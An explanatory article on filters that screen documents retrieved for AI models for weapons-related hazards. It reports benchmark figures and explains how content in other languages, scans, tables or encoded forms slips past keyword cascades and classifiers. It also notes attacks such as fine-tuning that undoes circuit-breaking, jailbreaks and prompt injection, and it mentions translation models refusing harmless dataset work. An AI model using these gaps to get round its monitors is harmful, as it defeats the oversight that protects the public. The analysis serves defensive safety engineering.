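# Where Filters on Retrieved Documents Miss Hazardous Content: Languages, File Formats and Media

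## What a filter on retrieved documents does

A retrieval hazard filter is software that checks what a search engine or another tool returns to an AI model and blocks, redacts or flags hazardous content before the model reads it. The model is usually a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of it. Without tools, the model can draw only on what it learned in training. Many products now connect it to tools that let it search the web, open the resulting pages and use them in its answer. The reader model is the model that receives the retrieved content and answers the user.

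The hazards are mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Much of the science behind them is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses, so developers cannot simply block the whole subject. They can remove the most hazardous text from the training data so that the model never learns it, and screen the text that later reaches the model through its tools.

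### What a model can do with a passage it never learned

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how much filtering the training data achieves by itself. The study trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove dual-use biology. The filter was a cascade, in which a fast first stage selects the documents that a second stage, which takes more compute, will check. A keyword list flagged any document with two or more listed terms, and a small classifier then checked the flagged documents. About 92% of documents were not flagged and so skipped the classifier. The strictest version dropped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set.

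The filtering worked well within its limits. On questions about harmless proxies for bioweapons knowledge, the filtered models scored at about chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. They also held up against 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text on the same subjects. Their general abilities showed no visible damage.

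The team then tested the models with the missing material supplied. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. Each question needed a single answer that an expert would already know. A non-expert had to find the question hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The team ran every model closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with a passage containing the answer in the prompt. The filtered models and the unfiltered baseline both performed well open-book.

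This test is easy by design. It shows that a small model without instruction tuning can read an answer off a page, but not that it could piece together a method from scattered papers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code, provides a little evidence on that harder task. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten questions that require a thorough literature search and that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. The sample is small, and choosing questions that o3 usually failed favours the agent. Still, the result fits the expectation that better retrieval lets a model do more than it could from memory alone.

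O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on the cleaned data and then given circuit-breaking resisted answering even when supplied with a passage containing the answer. Circuit-breaking is a further round of training, after the main one, that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text and tries to leave its processing of ordinary text alone. No combination of defences they tried withstood attackers who first fine-tuned the model on hazardous text (that is, trained it a little more) and then supplied the passage. Even fine-tuning on harmless general text quickly undid circuit-breaking.

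Fine-tuning requires access to the model's parameters or a service that offers fine-tuning, so this attack matters most for models that anyone can download. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, O'Brien and colleagues see the open-book result as partly good news. A provider could keep dual-use knowledge out of the model and put it in a database that only trusted users can access. The provider would then decide who gets what at the point of retrieval, which is where a retrieval hazard filter operates.

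Training data filtering has since improved. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in topic and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. A model that knows so little medicine might in principle find a medical passage harder to follow. However, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had no such trouble with biology, and a stronger reader model should have less trouble.

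### From a fetched page to a decision

Suppose a developer wanted to keep a reader model away from practical instructions on beekeeping. The filter would work in four steps.

1. **Fetch.** The reader model sends a query or an address, and the tool returns a web page, a PDF, an image or a spreadsheet. A developer can also step in before this point by refusing some addresses outright: OpenAI bars ChatGPT agent from certain websites associated with harmful or illicit activities.
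2. **Convert to text.** The classifier typically takes plain text, so other software strips out the page's layout code, or pulls the text layer from the PDF, and cuts the result into passages of a manageable length. If the conversion drops something, the classifier never scores it.
3. **Classify.** A hazard classifier, a model that scores content for one defined hazard, gives each passage a number, say from 0 to 1, for how strongly it resembles beekeeping instructions.
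4. **Act.** If the score passes a set threshold, the filter can block the document, redact the offending passages and deliver the rest, or flag the document and let it through.

If the last step blocks a whole review article because of one paragraph, it also withholds the harmless text. Rathi and Radford give some reason to prefer redaction: removing medical tokens from training data reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less damage to ability in neighbouring biology. Their experiments concerned training, though, and in retrieval a capable model may be able to guess a short redacted passage from the text around it.

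Flagging does not change the conversation in progress, but it allows slower and better checks afterwards. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections against CBRN misuse, the company runs classifiers offline alongside its real-time ones, and the offline ones can perform better because nobody is waiting for the answer.

### Measuring the errors

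A filter can miss a hazardous item or stop a harmless one, and the usual measures count these errors in different ways. For example, if 50 of 1,000 retrieved pages give beekeeping instructions and the filter flags 60 pages, 40 of them correctly, it has missed 10 pages and wrongly flagged 20.

Recall is the share of hazardous items that the filter catches, here 40 out of 50, or 0.80. Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact hazardous, here 40 out of 60, or 0.67. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags, here 20 out of 950, or about 2%. F1 combines recall and precision into their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

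F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the beekeeping filter that gives 0.73.

Precision depends heavily on how rare the hazard is. If the same filter runs on 10,000 pages, still with 50 about beekeeping, recall stays at 0.80 and the false positive rate at 2%. But the filter now flags about 209 harmless pages along with the 40 right ones, so precision drops to 0.16. Real search results contain very little hazardous material, so precision measured on a test set half full of hazards will be much higher than a deployed filter achieves. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on this mix, although they do change if the hazardous items become harder to recognise.

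A lower threshold catches more hazardous pages but also blocks more harmless ones. For most of their experiments, Rathi and Radford used the threshold that gave the highest F1, which treats recall and precision as equally important. A developer who considers missing a weapons protocol much worse than blocking harmless biology pages will instead fix a minimum recall first. False positives are still a real problem for biologists, however. After Anthropic retrained a classifier on fresh examples of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), its false-positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

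### The two-tier monitor in ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and, as a precaution, treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its own risk framework. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests. On hard prompts from red teamers (testers who play the attacker) with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the model alone responded safely 87.9% of the time. OpenAI added a monitor to catch the remaining unsafe responses.

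The monitor first uses a fast classifier to check whether content is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model places it in OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threats. The taxonomy separates weaponization, which has hardly any legitimate use, from high-risk dual-use help with designing, altering or growing a self-replicating agent, and from low-risk general explanation. The category determines whether the user may see the response.

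| Stage | Task | Test material | Recall | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topical classifier | Tell biology from everything else | Prompts and answers resembling real traffic, with synthetic labels | 0.960 | 0.737 | 0.834 |
| Reasoning monitor | Tell weaponization and high-risk dual-use content from other biology | Deliberately hard prompts and answers, with labels from biology experts | 0.838 | 0.647 | 0.730 |

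OpenAI set the topical classifier's threshold to give a recall of at least 0.95. The classifier's low precision does little harm, since a cooking question wrongly sent to the second stage only wastes some computing. Low precision in the reasoning monitor is worse for users. Experts had labeled about a third of what it flagged in the test set as harmless, and OpenAI says it accepts blocking some safe uses in return for recall.

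Multiplying the two recall figures, which gives 80%, doesn't estimate the share of hazardous content that the pair catches. The 0.960 is the topical classifier's recall for biology in general. Its recall for hazardous biology could be higher or lower, and OpenAI gives no figure for it. The 0.838 is the reasoning monitor's recall on a set that OpenAI stocked with borderline cases and jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version of the monitor, so it probably understates performance on ordinary traffic. In any cascade, the second stage examines only what the first stage forwards, so the reasoning monitor can't catch anything the topical classifier misses.

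Outside testers tested the whole system with web browsing available. Sixteen red teamers made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds and 25 reported that the agent had refused something harmless. For each of the 16, OpenAI either patched the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. FAR.AI, a safety research group, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial vulnerabilities. It judged the agent more resilient than comparable models, but warned that the defences rely so heavily on monitoring during reasoning and tool use that the monitoring could become a single point of failure.

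The monitor runs on all of the agent's traffic and scans user messages, "external tool calls" and the final output. OpenAI does not specify whether a tool call here includes the page that comes back. If it does, the monitor also filters retrieved pages for hazardous content. If it covers only the outgoing request, a hazardous page can reach the reader model unchecked by this monitor, which would next check the final answer. OpenAI acknowledges that a user may briefly see disallowed biology in the agent's visible working before the monitor blocks the final answer, although that material could come from the model's memory as easily as from a page.

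### Guard models, and what developers disclose

OpenAI measured both stages on prompts and generated answers, the usual inputs of a guard model, which is a general safety classifier for chat systems that usually covers many kinds of harm. A retrieval hazard filter covers fewer harms, but its input is more awkward. A prompt is short and often gives some sign of what the user wants, whereas a retrieved paper may run to forty pages, was not written with this user in mind, and may have its one hazardous paragraph deep in the methods section. Most published error rates come from guard models on chat prompts and answers, so applying them to retrieved documents is an inference.

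Anthropic places its real-time CBRN classifiers at the same two points, the model's inputs and its outputs. A retrieved page is technically an input, but Anthropic's description doesn't specify whether the classifiers score it. In tests before release, the classifiers blocked 64.6% of the items in WMDP, a public set of questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and 72.3% of those in the Virology Capabilities Test. These are not strictly recall figures, because both sets leave out the most dangerous questions and Anthropic never expected to block everything in them. An item also counted as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the answer, whereas a filter on retrieved documents can score only the document. The virology test includes images, but Anthropic reports only one figure for the whole test.

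OpenAI has since added activation classifiers, described in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which monitor the internal state of the two larger models as they write and can interrupt an unsafe answer. These act after the reader model has taken in whatever it retrieved. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes the biological filters on the largest of those models as classifiers that block users' queries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company extended monitoring to every use of tools in the model's public deployment, which it says takes significant computing power. That monitoring looks for misalignment, meaning the model acting outside what its users and developers intend, but a model can open a page of hazardous instructions without being misaligned.

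Both 2026 cards also cover prompt injection, in which a page or message carries instructions meant to hijack the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910 out of 1 against such attacks in search results and function calls. These tests involve retrieved content but address a different danger, since a model that ignores a planted instruction can still use everything else on the page, including any hazardous information.

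OpenAI introduced its image tests with ChatGPT agent and repeated them for both later models. The tests pair pictures with disallowed requests and score whether the model's own response is safe. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI also translated a set of expert-level questions into other languages and measured how accurately the agent answered them. It published no scores for that agent's monitor by language or on images.

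## How a filter comes to miss a document

A filter that catches nearly every English page on a subject may still let the same instructions through in another language or file format. A coverage gap is a language, format or medium in which the filter's recall is much lower than in English prose although the reader model can still use the content. Suppose the filter catches 40 of 100 scanned pages of hazardous instructions, and 25 of the 60 it misses are so faded that the reader model can't make them out either. The gap then consists of the other 35 pages. For any one form of content:

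exposure = (1 − recall) × share of the missed items that the reader model can use

For the scans, that gives 0.60 × 0.58, or 0.35. It gives 0.05 for English prose, where recall is 0.95 and the reader model can use everything it receives. There is no agreed cutoff for "much lower", so a developer has to pick one and state it.

A gap requires some difference between the filter and the reader model, because content that neither can read is not a gap. MITRE's *Interpretation Conflict*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers this kind of problem, in which one product handles an input differently from another and acts wrongly as a result. If the filter and the reader model both work from the same extracted text, a table that the extraction software dropped is missing for both. A gap opens when the reader model also receives an image of the page or can open the original file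 with its own tools. A gap can also open without any change to the filter, as when a developer replaces a text-only reader model with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text and may be able to read scans that neither the filter nor the old model could.

### One recipe in six forms

Take a filter for the harmless topic of brewing beer. It converts each document to plain text, and an English keyword list then decides which documents go on to a classifier trained on English prose. The reader model knows Finnish, accepts images and can transcribe speech. Such a filter can miss a document for four reasons:

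- The software never extracts the content, so there is nothing to score.
- The software extracts the content in damaged form, with words misread or their order scrambled.
- The cheap first stage lets the document through, and the classifier never examines it.
- The classifier examines the document and fails to recognise it.

The same brewing instructions could reach this filter in six forms.

| Form | What the filter has to work with | Cause of the miss | What can go wrong after a fix |
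| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English web page | Clean text full of listed words | None, normally | Not applicable |
| Finnish web page | Clean text with few or no listed words | First stage lets it through | The classifier doesn't recognise Finnish |
| Scan of a printed page | Nothing, because a plain scan has no text layer (the machine-readable text stored in a PDF) | Never extracted | Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts an image of text into text, misreads words |
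| Flow diagram | The caption at most | Never extracted | OCR returns the labels in the boxes but loses the arrows |
| Table of times and temperatures | Numbers and headings run together | Damaged | The repaired table has too few listed words to pass the first stage |
| Recorded lecture | A title and a short description | Never extracted | The transcript garbles brewing terms |

The last column shows why a single repair is often not enough. A developer who adds OCR for scans can extract their text, but the text may contain errors. If OCR misreads the words on the keyword list, the page still never reaches the classifier.

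Damaged text can leave a gap even when the reader model receives the same damaged version, because a large model can often infer a misread word from context, which a keyword list can't do. Content that the software never extracts leaves a gap only if the reader model can get it another way.

### What extraction loses

Even ordinary English web pages lose text before they reach a classifier. An extractor is a program that tries to return only the main content of a web page, without menus, adverts and other clutter. Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, ran 13 extractors on about 1,500 pages and compared the words each one returned with a reference text. The best extractors reached an F1 of about 0.93 on articles. On more structured pages, such as forums and product listings, the scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.84.

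Several extractors delete whatever a page's code labels as a comment, because comments on a news site are clutter. On a forum, this removes the discussion itself. A filter that reads only the extracted text could then miss a brewing recipe in a forum reply, while a reader model that opens the full page could still read it. Foley built one of the extractors and tuned it on these pages, but all six systems he compares by page type do worse on forums and product pages than on articles.

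The choice of extractor can also change a later filter's result. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common extractors on the same web crawl and put each output through the same pipeline for selecting good training text. Only 39% of the pages that survived did so with more than one extractor. Some of the difference arose because the pipeline also removed near-duplicates, and it was built to select for quality, not to detect hazards. But a hazard classifier works from the same kind of input, and there is no obvious reason for it to be less sensitive to the choice of extractor. Pooling the results of all three extractors recovered more pages. A retrieval hazard filter could similarly score each extractor's version of a page and act on the highest score.

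Damaged text is harder to notice than missing text, since the filter still receives something. Li and colleagues saw one extractor merge the columns of tables and another lose the contents of cells. *AICC* (2025), which argues for a rival parser, shows examples of common extractors stripping the indentation from code and flattening tables into running text. Extraction can also fail completely. In *PACE* (2026), a widely used extractor scored an F1 of 0.000 on one website's financial tables.

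### What the first stage lets through

Developers build cascades because a good classifier is expensive to run and most content is harmless. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI processors that summarises how large developers screen their traffic, Google's cascade passes about 8% of traffic from a cheap first stage to a larger model. It outperforms the larger model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, but the larger model never examines the other 92% of traffic.

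The training-data filter in *Deep Ignorance* is a useful model of the problem because O'Brien and colleagues documented its first stage in detail. It was never used on search results, but a filter on retrieved documents could have the same structure. The first stage, a keyword list, passed 91.58% of the pretraining documents without further review, or about 375 million out of 410 million. If one in 10,000 of those were hazardous, about 37,500 hazardous documents would have bypassed the classifier.

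To make the list, the team had a language model pull scientific terms out of 15,231 papers on the unwanted subjects and then confirm that each term was relevant. They kept 6,178 terms, all at least moderately specific to those papers. On their own test sets, the list caught about 98% of the unwanted documents.

That figure comes from test documents drawn from the same collection as the papers behind the list. Some were originals, and others were rewrites by a language model in the style of a lecture, an exam or an article. A second test set added about 1,000 unwanted documents from the web, and measured recall rose from 98.02% to 98.21%. But the team had drawn those web documents from the ones that the list had already flagged, so the list was bound to catch them. The rise is as large as it would be if the list caught every one. Neither figure is good evidence about web documents that the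 list passed.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the list removed much of what it was meant to. The team tested its models on multiple-choice proxy questions, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. The model trained on data filtered with only the list scored about 35%, compared with 43% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. But the corpus was in English, and a list of English terms works poorly on other languages. An English brewing list would contain "wort" and "hops", so a Finnish recipe that uses "vierre" and "humala" would pass unless it happened to include two terms that the languages share.

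The arithmetic of a two-stage cascade is simple:

recall of the cascade = recall of the first stage × recall of the second stage on what it receives

A first stage with a recall of 0.96 forwards 96 out of 100 hazardous documents to the second stage. If the second stage catches 84% of those, the two stages together catch about 81, a recall of 0.96 × 0.84 ≈ 0.81. The 0.96 and 0.84 are OpenAI's rounded scores for its ChatGPT agent monitor, but they come from different test sets, so the combined recall is only an illustration.

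The condition "on what it receives" matters because a developer who tests the second stage alone, on all 100 documents, can multiply the two figures only if the stages make their mistakes independently, as *Cascade Detector Analysis and Application to Biomedical Microscopy* (2025) assumes in its derivation. Otherwise the result depends on how many documents both stages miss. If the 4 documents that the first stage misses are among the 16 that the second would miss, the cascade catches 84. If the stages have no misses in common, it catches 80.

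With figures this high, the overlap hardly matters. It matters much more that the cascade can't catch a document its first stage doesn't forward. If the keyword list forwards 10 out of 100 Finnish brewing pages, the filter will catch at most 10, even with an excellent multilingual classifier as the second stage.

A filter misses fewer hazardous documents when its first stage forwards more documents to the main model, but this takes more computation. *WebOverlay* (2026) measured this trade-off on a different task, detecting pop-ups that cover web pages. With a lightweight detector in front of the main model, forwarding 89% of the pages kept 95% of the pop-ups, while forwarding 47% kept 69%. The detector ranked pages badly, and a better one would lose less. A first stage that works well on English prose and badly on scans would therefore lose a larger share of the hazardous documents that are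 scans.

Another design forwards the items on which the lightweight classifier is unsure. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested this and found that widening the range of scores counted as unsure changed F1 by only a few thousandths on four of five test sets. This design can miss documents outside the classifier's coverage, because an English classifier, for example, may give a Finnish page a confident score near zero and so not forward it.

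Forwarding documents to a second stage based on their format seems more promising. *KidsNanny* (2026), an image filter for child safety, forwards any image that its first stage flags as suspicious or ambiguous, and any image in which OCR detects text, even if the picture looks harmless. A brewing filter could likewise forward any document that is not English prose.

### When the classifier reads the text and gets it wrong

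Sometimes extraction works and the first stage passes the document on, but the classifier still gives it a low score, most likely because it doesn't resemble the training examples. O'Brien and colleagues warned that their own second-stage classifier might do badly on lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions, because almost all of its labelled examples were scientific papers. To counter this, they added the rewritten versions to the training set. The rewrites probably help with style, but a language model turning a paper into a lecture will tend to keep the paper's vocabulary, which a real lecturer may not use.

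A hazardous passage can also be a small part of a harmless document. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on English documents but learned some basic French from the short French quotations inside them. Anyone sorting those documents by language would have correctly labelled them English. Similarly, a history of a Belgian abbey that contains two paragraphs of brewing instructions is not really about brewing, and a classifier that gives the whole text one score may well let it pass.

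A filter can catch more hazardous documents if it splits long ones into chunks. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier scored each chunk of a long document and flagged the whole document if any chunk exceeded the threshold. They set the threshold low, at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two-stage filter then removed 4.96% of the documents in the final phase of training, compared with 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5. A low threshold catches some hazardous documents to which the classifier gives low scores, but it has no effect on documents that the keyword list lets through, because they never reach the classifier.

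### Why a good average can hide a gap

Suppose 80% of the hazardous items that a filter meets are in English prose, where its recall is 0.95. Another 10% are in other languages, with a recall of 0.70, and the last 10% are scans, with a recall of 0.40. Overall recall is the average weighted by those shares:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.87

A developer who saw only the overall recall of 0.87 would have little reason to look further. Yet the filter misses 13 of every 100 hazardous items, and 6 of those 13 are scans. Overall recall also depends on the mix of items. If half of the hazardous items were English prose, a quarter were in other languages and a quarter were scans, the same filter would have a recall of 0.75. A test set of only English prose would give 0.95 for either mix.

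Foley's extraction scores are a real example of this effect. One popular extractor has an overall F1 of 0.79, but it scores 0.92 on articles and 0.52 on pages that display a grid of products. Articles make up just over half of his pages. Most earlier benchmarks consisted largely of news articles, so they could not have shown this difference.

The form on which the filter has the lowest recall also matters because the same instructions often exist in several versions, and the reader model needs only one of them. If a search returns an English page, a Finnish page and a scan of the same recipe, the filter has to stop all three. With the recalls above, and if its errors are independent, the probability that it does so is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.40, or about 27%.

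### Normalising the content and checking the answer

The gaps described so far are accidental. People can also deliberately encode text so that a filter fails to recognise it while a capable reader model still understands it.

The first defence against both problems is to normalise content, or convert it to one standard form, before classifying it. MITRE's *CWE-180*, the catalogue entry for software that validates input too early, recommends decoding input into the application's own internal form before checking it. It also warns against decoding the same input twice, since the second pass can produce something dangerous after the check. For a retrieval hazard filter, the safest arrangement is probably to give the reader model exactly the version that the classifier scored. That version lacks layout and images that the reader model may need, and a developer who passes those along has to check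 them separately.

Normalising can't help with a document that the classifier fails to recognise, so the filter should check the reader model's output too. By the time the reader model answers, it has usually turned the Finnish scan or the recorded lecture into ordinary text in the user's language, which is often easier to classify than the original. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic classifiers that judge each answer together with the prompt that led to it. An output check can still miss hazardous content, because a user can ask for the answer in a language that the classifier handles badly, and an agent can act on what it read without writing it out.

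The same paper tests a linear probe, a very simple classifier that works on the internal activations of the model it protects. The best probe resisted attacks almost as well as separate, much larger classifiers. In principle, a probe is well suited to closing coverage gaps, because it works from whatever the reader model has processed, with no extractor or keyword list in between. It can still fail to recognise content unlike its training examples. The paper's results are for conversations, and retrieved documents are usually much longer. *Exstill* reports that the hardest part of building Google's probes was moving from short inputs to long ones.

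## Hazardous documents in languages other than English

Several groups have measured how well safety classifiers work outside English, nearly always by testing guard models on chat prompts. They report how much recall a classifier trained on English examples loses when it receives the same request in another language, and how much of that loss further training can restore.

### Guard models outside English

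Vajjala (2025), in *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models*, ran five classifiers on prompts in 18 languages: OpenAI's online moderation service and four publicly downloadable guard models (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two sizes of Granite Guardian). All five appear to have been trained only on English examples.

Three of the four test sets contain only harmful prompts, so the share of prompts that a classifier flags is its recall. Native speakers translated one of them, MultiJail, from English into nine languages. XSafety consists of machine translations that people checked. Aya Red-teaming contains prompts made separately for each of eight languages.

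Every classifier's recall varied widely from language to language. Granite Guardian did best, and Vajjala suspects that its underlying model is better at languages other than English. But the smaller Granite Guardian missed some translated prompts that it had caught in English, including one that it missed in five of MultiJail's ten languages.

*CultureGuard*, by Joshi, Paul and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), gives exact scores for nine languages. NVIDIA had already made its Nemotron guard by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on English safety data. To make CultureGuard, the team started from the same underlying model, translated the English data into eight other languages, adapted some examples to local culture and added synthetic jailbreaks. They also tested PolyGuard-Qwen, a guard from *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages.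 About three-quarters of those examples are machine translations, and the rest are real conversations.

The table gives each guard's F1 on CultureGuard's test prompts.

| Language | Nemotron guard (English training) | Llama Guard 3 | Granite Guardian 3.3 | PolyGuard-Qwen | CultureGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Spanish | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
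| German | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Chinese | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| French | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Hindi | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Thai | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Arabic | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Japanese | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The Nemotron guard is about as good as the best of the others in English, but it scores far below PolyGuard-Qwen and CultureGuard in every other language. Similarity to English doesn't help it much, since it scores slightly lower in French than in Chinese. Granite Guardian 3.3 averages 0.75, but it scores above 0.8 in the European languages and only 0.46 in Thai. The two guards with multilingual training score nearly the same in every language in the table.

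Translation accounts for almost all of CultureGuard's improvement. A version that Joshi and colleagues trained on plain translations, without cultural adaptation or extra jailbreaks, also averaged 0.85.

CultureGuard and PolyGuard-Qwen tie on this test, but PolyGuard-Qwen leads by 0.85 to 0.79 on PolyGuard's test set, over the same nine languages. Each guard does best when judged by its own team's labels. The English-trained guard does badly on both sets, scoring 0.83 in English and averaging 0.58 on PolyGuard's set.

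Kumar and colleagues found even larger drops on collections of abusive text. DuoGuard, a small guard model, caught 94% of the toxic passages in an English set, 74% in a Portuguese set, 9% in a set of Thai tweets and under 1% in a Ukrainian set. The four sets differ in more than language, so the exact sizes of the drops mean little, but DuoGuard effectively failed on the Ukrainian set.

The translated test sets also have a flaw that exaggerates some gaps. On XSafety, the Nemotron guard's recall falls from 0.70 in English to 0.11 in Japanese. CultureGuard's falls too, from 0.81 in English to between 0.47 and 0.50 in all six other languages, although it had trained on every one of them. Such an even drop suggests a difference between the test sets. If a set contains only harmful prompts, a guard has no harmless ones to flag by mistake, so precision is 1 and F1 follows from recall alone:

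F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall)

The XSafety scores in the six other languages fit this formula. The English scores don't, because a recall of 0.81 with an F1 of 0.76 implies a precision of about 0.72. The English version must therefore include some prompts labeled harmless, while the other versions apparently count every prompt as harmful. A guard that correctly passes a harmless question in German then gets a lower recall score. Vajjala found such questions in these sets, including one in MultiJail that asks who the people getting married are.

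Aya Red-teaming gives a fairer comparison, since its scores fit the formula in every language, including English. The Nemotron guard caught 81% of the English prompts, 63% of the Spanish, 57% of the French, 55% of the Hindi and 28% of the Arabic. CultureGuard caught between 90% and 97% in all five. The prompts differ between languages, but none were translated from English, so awkward translation alone does not explain the gap between languages.

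### Why English training doesn't carry over

Poor comprehension of languages such as Japanese and Arabic probably doesn't fully explain the Nemotron guard's errors. Joshi and colleagues also had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the general-purpose model from which they built CultureGuard, classify the same prompts from written instructions, with no safety fine-tuning. It averaged 0.78 over the nine languages, compared with 0.64 for the Nemotron guard, which NVIDIA had fine-tuned in English. The underlying model could already separate harmful from harmless prompts in these languages fairly well, and English fine-tuning seems to have made it worse at this.

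Classifiers trained only on English can miss harmful texts in other languages, probably because of where fine-tuning places the decision boundary. A classifier converts each text into a long list of numbers that represents its content, and training finds a boundary between the lists for harmful and harmless texts. Texts with the same meaning in English and Japanese get similar but not identical lists, so a boundary that separates the English examples can put some Japanese texts on the wrong side. English-only training would not correct these errors.

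As expected, training on a few more languages helps a great deal. Joshi and colleagues trained their guard on progressively larger sets of languages and averaged its F1 over 17 languages, many of them not in the training sets. The average was 0.79 with English and Hindi and rose to 0.84 when they added Arabic and Japanese. Going from four languages to twelve raised it only to 0.85.

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, claim that a guard trained on 13 languages works in 100. They grouped the languages into eight clusters by how similarly an existing multilingual model represents the same sentences in each, then trained the guard on one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster. They tested it on 11 low-resource languages (those with little digital text for training models) that it had not trained on. The larger version's average F1 was between 0.83 and 0.86 in each, against 0.86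 in English. A version trained only on Hindi scored as well on Sindhi (0.86) as one trained directly on Sindhi.

These results call for some caution because Bansal and Mishra work for Repello AI, which developed the guard, and because both the training data and the non-English tests were machine-translated. On a dataset of naturally collected text about cultural harms, the larger version scored only 0.57. They take this as a sign that the results on translated text overstate the guard's performance.

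#### Scarce and damaged training data

Most labelled safety data is in English, so developers translate it, and harmful text is harder to translate than ordinary text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI on its guard for prompts in 46 languages, describes the problems in unusual detail. Models asked to translate a harmful prompt sometimes refused, and at least one Swahili refusal ended up in the data labelled harmless. The company typically lost between 5% and 20% of the harmful examples in a language to refusals, and more in low-resource languages. One model got stuck repeating words in over a quarter of its Yoruba output.

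Checking the translations was also difficult. Astroware used a second model to confirm that each translated prompt kept its harmful intent. In an Amharic trial, this model rejected 29 out of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate. The company then turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. NVIDIA used Google Translate for CultureGuard partly because, unlike language models, it doesn't refuse to translate harmful text.

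#### Uneven tokenisation

A tokeniser is software that splits text into tokens. It learns from a large body of text which strings of letters get their own token. A common English word is usually a single token, but the tokeniser splits a word from a language that is rare in that body of text into several short fragments. Most of these fragments mean little by themselves, so a classifier has to work out the word's meaning from them together.

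Icelandic had the lowest average of Bansal and Mishra's 11 languages with the larger guard and the second lowest, after Thai, with the smaller one. It uses the Latin alphabet, like Slovenian and Galician, on which the guard did well. Bansal and Mishra attribute its low scores to its words changing form a great deal and so breaking into more pieces. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the drop of 0.04 from English is small compared with what the English-trained guard lost.

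### The script shortcut

A guard can also flag harmless text because it is in another language. Astroware translated only the harmful prompts in an early version of its training data, so nearly all the non-Latin text was harmful and the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as evidence of harm. It classified a Chinese sentence meaning "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty.

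Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. To remedy this, Astroware translated every harmful prompt together with a harmless prompt on the same topic, so that each script appeared in both harmful and harmless prompts. The table shows how the two released sizes of HaloGuard then performed.

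| Language group | False positive rate, 0.8 billion parameters | Recall, 0.8 billion | False positive rate, 4 billion | Recall, 4 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 22% | 0.997 | 16% | 0.997 |
| European and Semitic | 16% | 0.990 | 13% | 0.987 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 23% | 0.986 | 18% | 0.981 |
| Arabic script | 23% | 0.980 | 18% | 0.974 |
| Indic | 69% | 0.942 | 61% | 0.907 |
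| Southeast Asian | 63% | 0.913 | 53% | 0.880 |

On the test in the table, the smaller guard's false positive rate in English is 22%, about the same as for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic, so the remedy seems to have worked for those languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* concludes that the guard over-flags every group other than English, but it compares the rates in the table with an English rate of 4.3% from a separate collection of benchmarks.

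The Indic and Southeast Asian rows probably describe one language each. Astroware's overall averages match a simple average over the 17 languages in PolyGuard's test set, which includes only one Indic language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai. If so, the guard flags about two-thirds of harmless prompts in Hindi and Thai, and the test does not cover Tamil or Vietnamese.

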